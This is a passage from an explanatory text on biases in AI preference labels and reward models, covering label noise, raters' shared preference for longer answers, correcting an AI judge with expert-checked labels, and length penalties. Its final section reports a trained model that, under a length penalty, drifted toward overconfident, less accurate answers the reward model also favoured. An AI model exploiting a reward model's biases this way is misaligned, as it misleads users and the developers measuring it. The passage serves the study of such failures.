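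The model was also robust to noise. Shifting every label by one step hardly affected its benchmark score, because it could adjust the gap it associated with each phrase. When a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones, the model did about as well as with clean labels, and it still learned something useful when half were replaced. Replacing a label at random is milder than flipping it, because a random label often still favours the right answer, so replacing half the labels reverses the preference on only about a quarter of pairs.

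### Correcting a shared bias

Clearer rules can close gaps in the guidelines, and adjudication, in which another person settles disputed labels, can catch slips. But if all the raters wrongly prefer the longer answer, no one disputes the label, so adjudication won't catch the mistake.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal the problem either. Wu had 50 people compare AI answers and justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, since 40% of the participants showed some awareness of the swaps, but a plausible explanation is still weak evidence that a label is right.

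A small set of carefully checked labels is more useful. Suppose an AI judge chooses the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. On 500 similar pairs that experts have also checked, the judge chooses the longer answer 71% of the time and the experts choose it 48% of the time. Subtracting this 23-point difference from 70% gives an estimate that experts would choose the longer answer in 47% of the 100,000 pairs.

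With so few checked pairs, the correction is itself uncertain. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of it when the bias is small:

share of the correction to apply = bias² / (bias² + variance of the correction)

The method applies half of the correction when the bias is as large as the correction's typical error, and nearly all of it when the bias is much larger. In experiments, this worked better than earlier methods that always removed the whole bias. The checked labels still have to be right. If the experts share the judge's preference for longer answers, the correction won't remove it.

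Developers can also penalise a known bias directly, but this may create a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected the training towards confidence, which the reward model also rewarded. A simpler explanation is that short answers leave less room to express doubt.

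In either case, checking the reward model on its original comparisons would not have revealed the problem, because the overconfident answers appeared only after training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the trained chatbot for several biases at once, along with its accuracy. They reviewed 30 published bias corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating or strengthening another.
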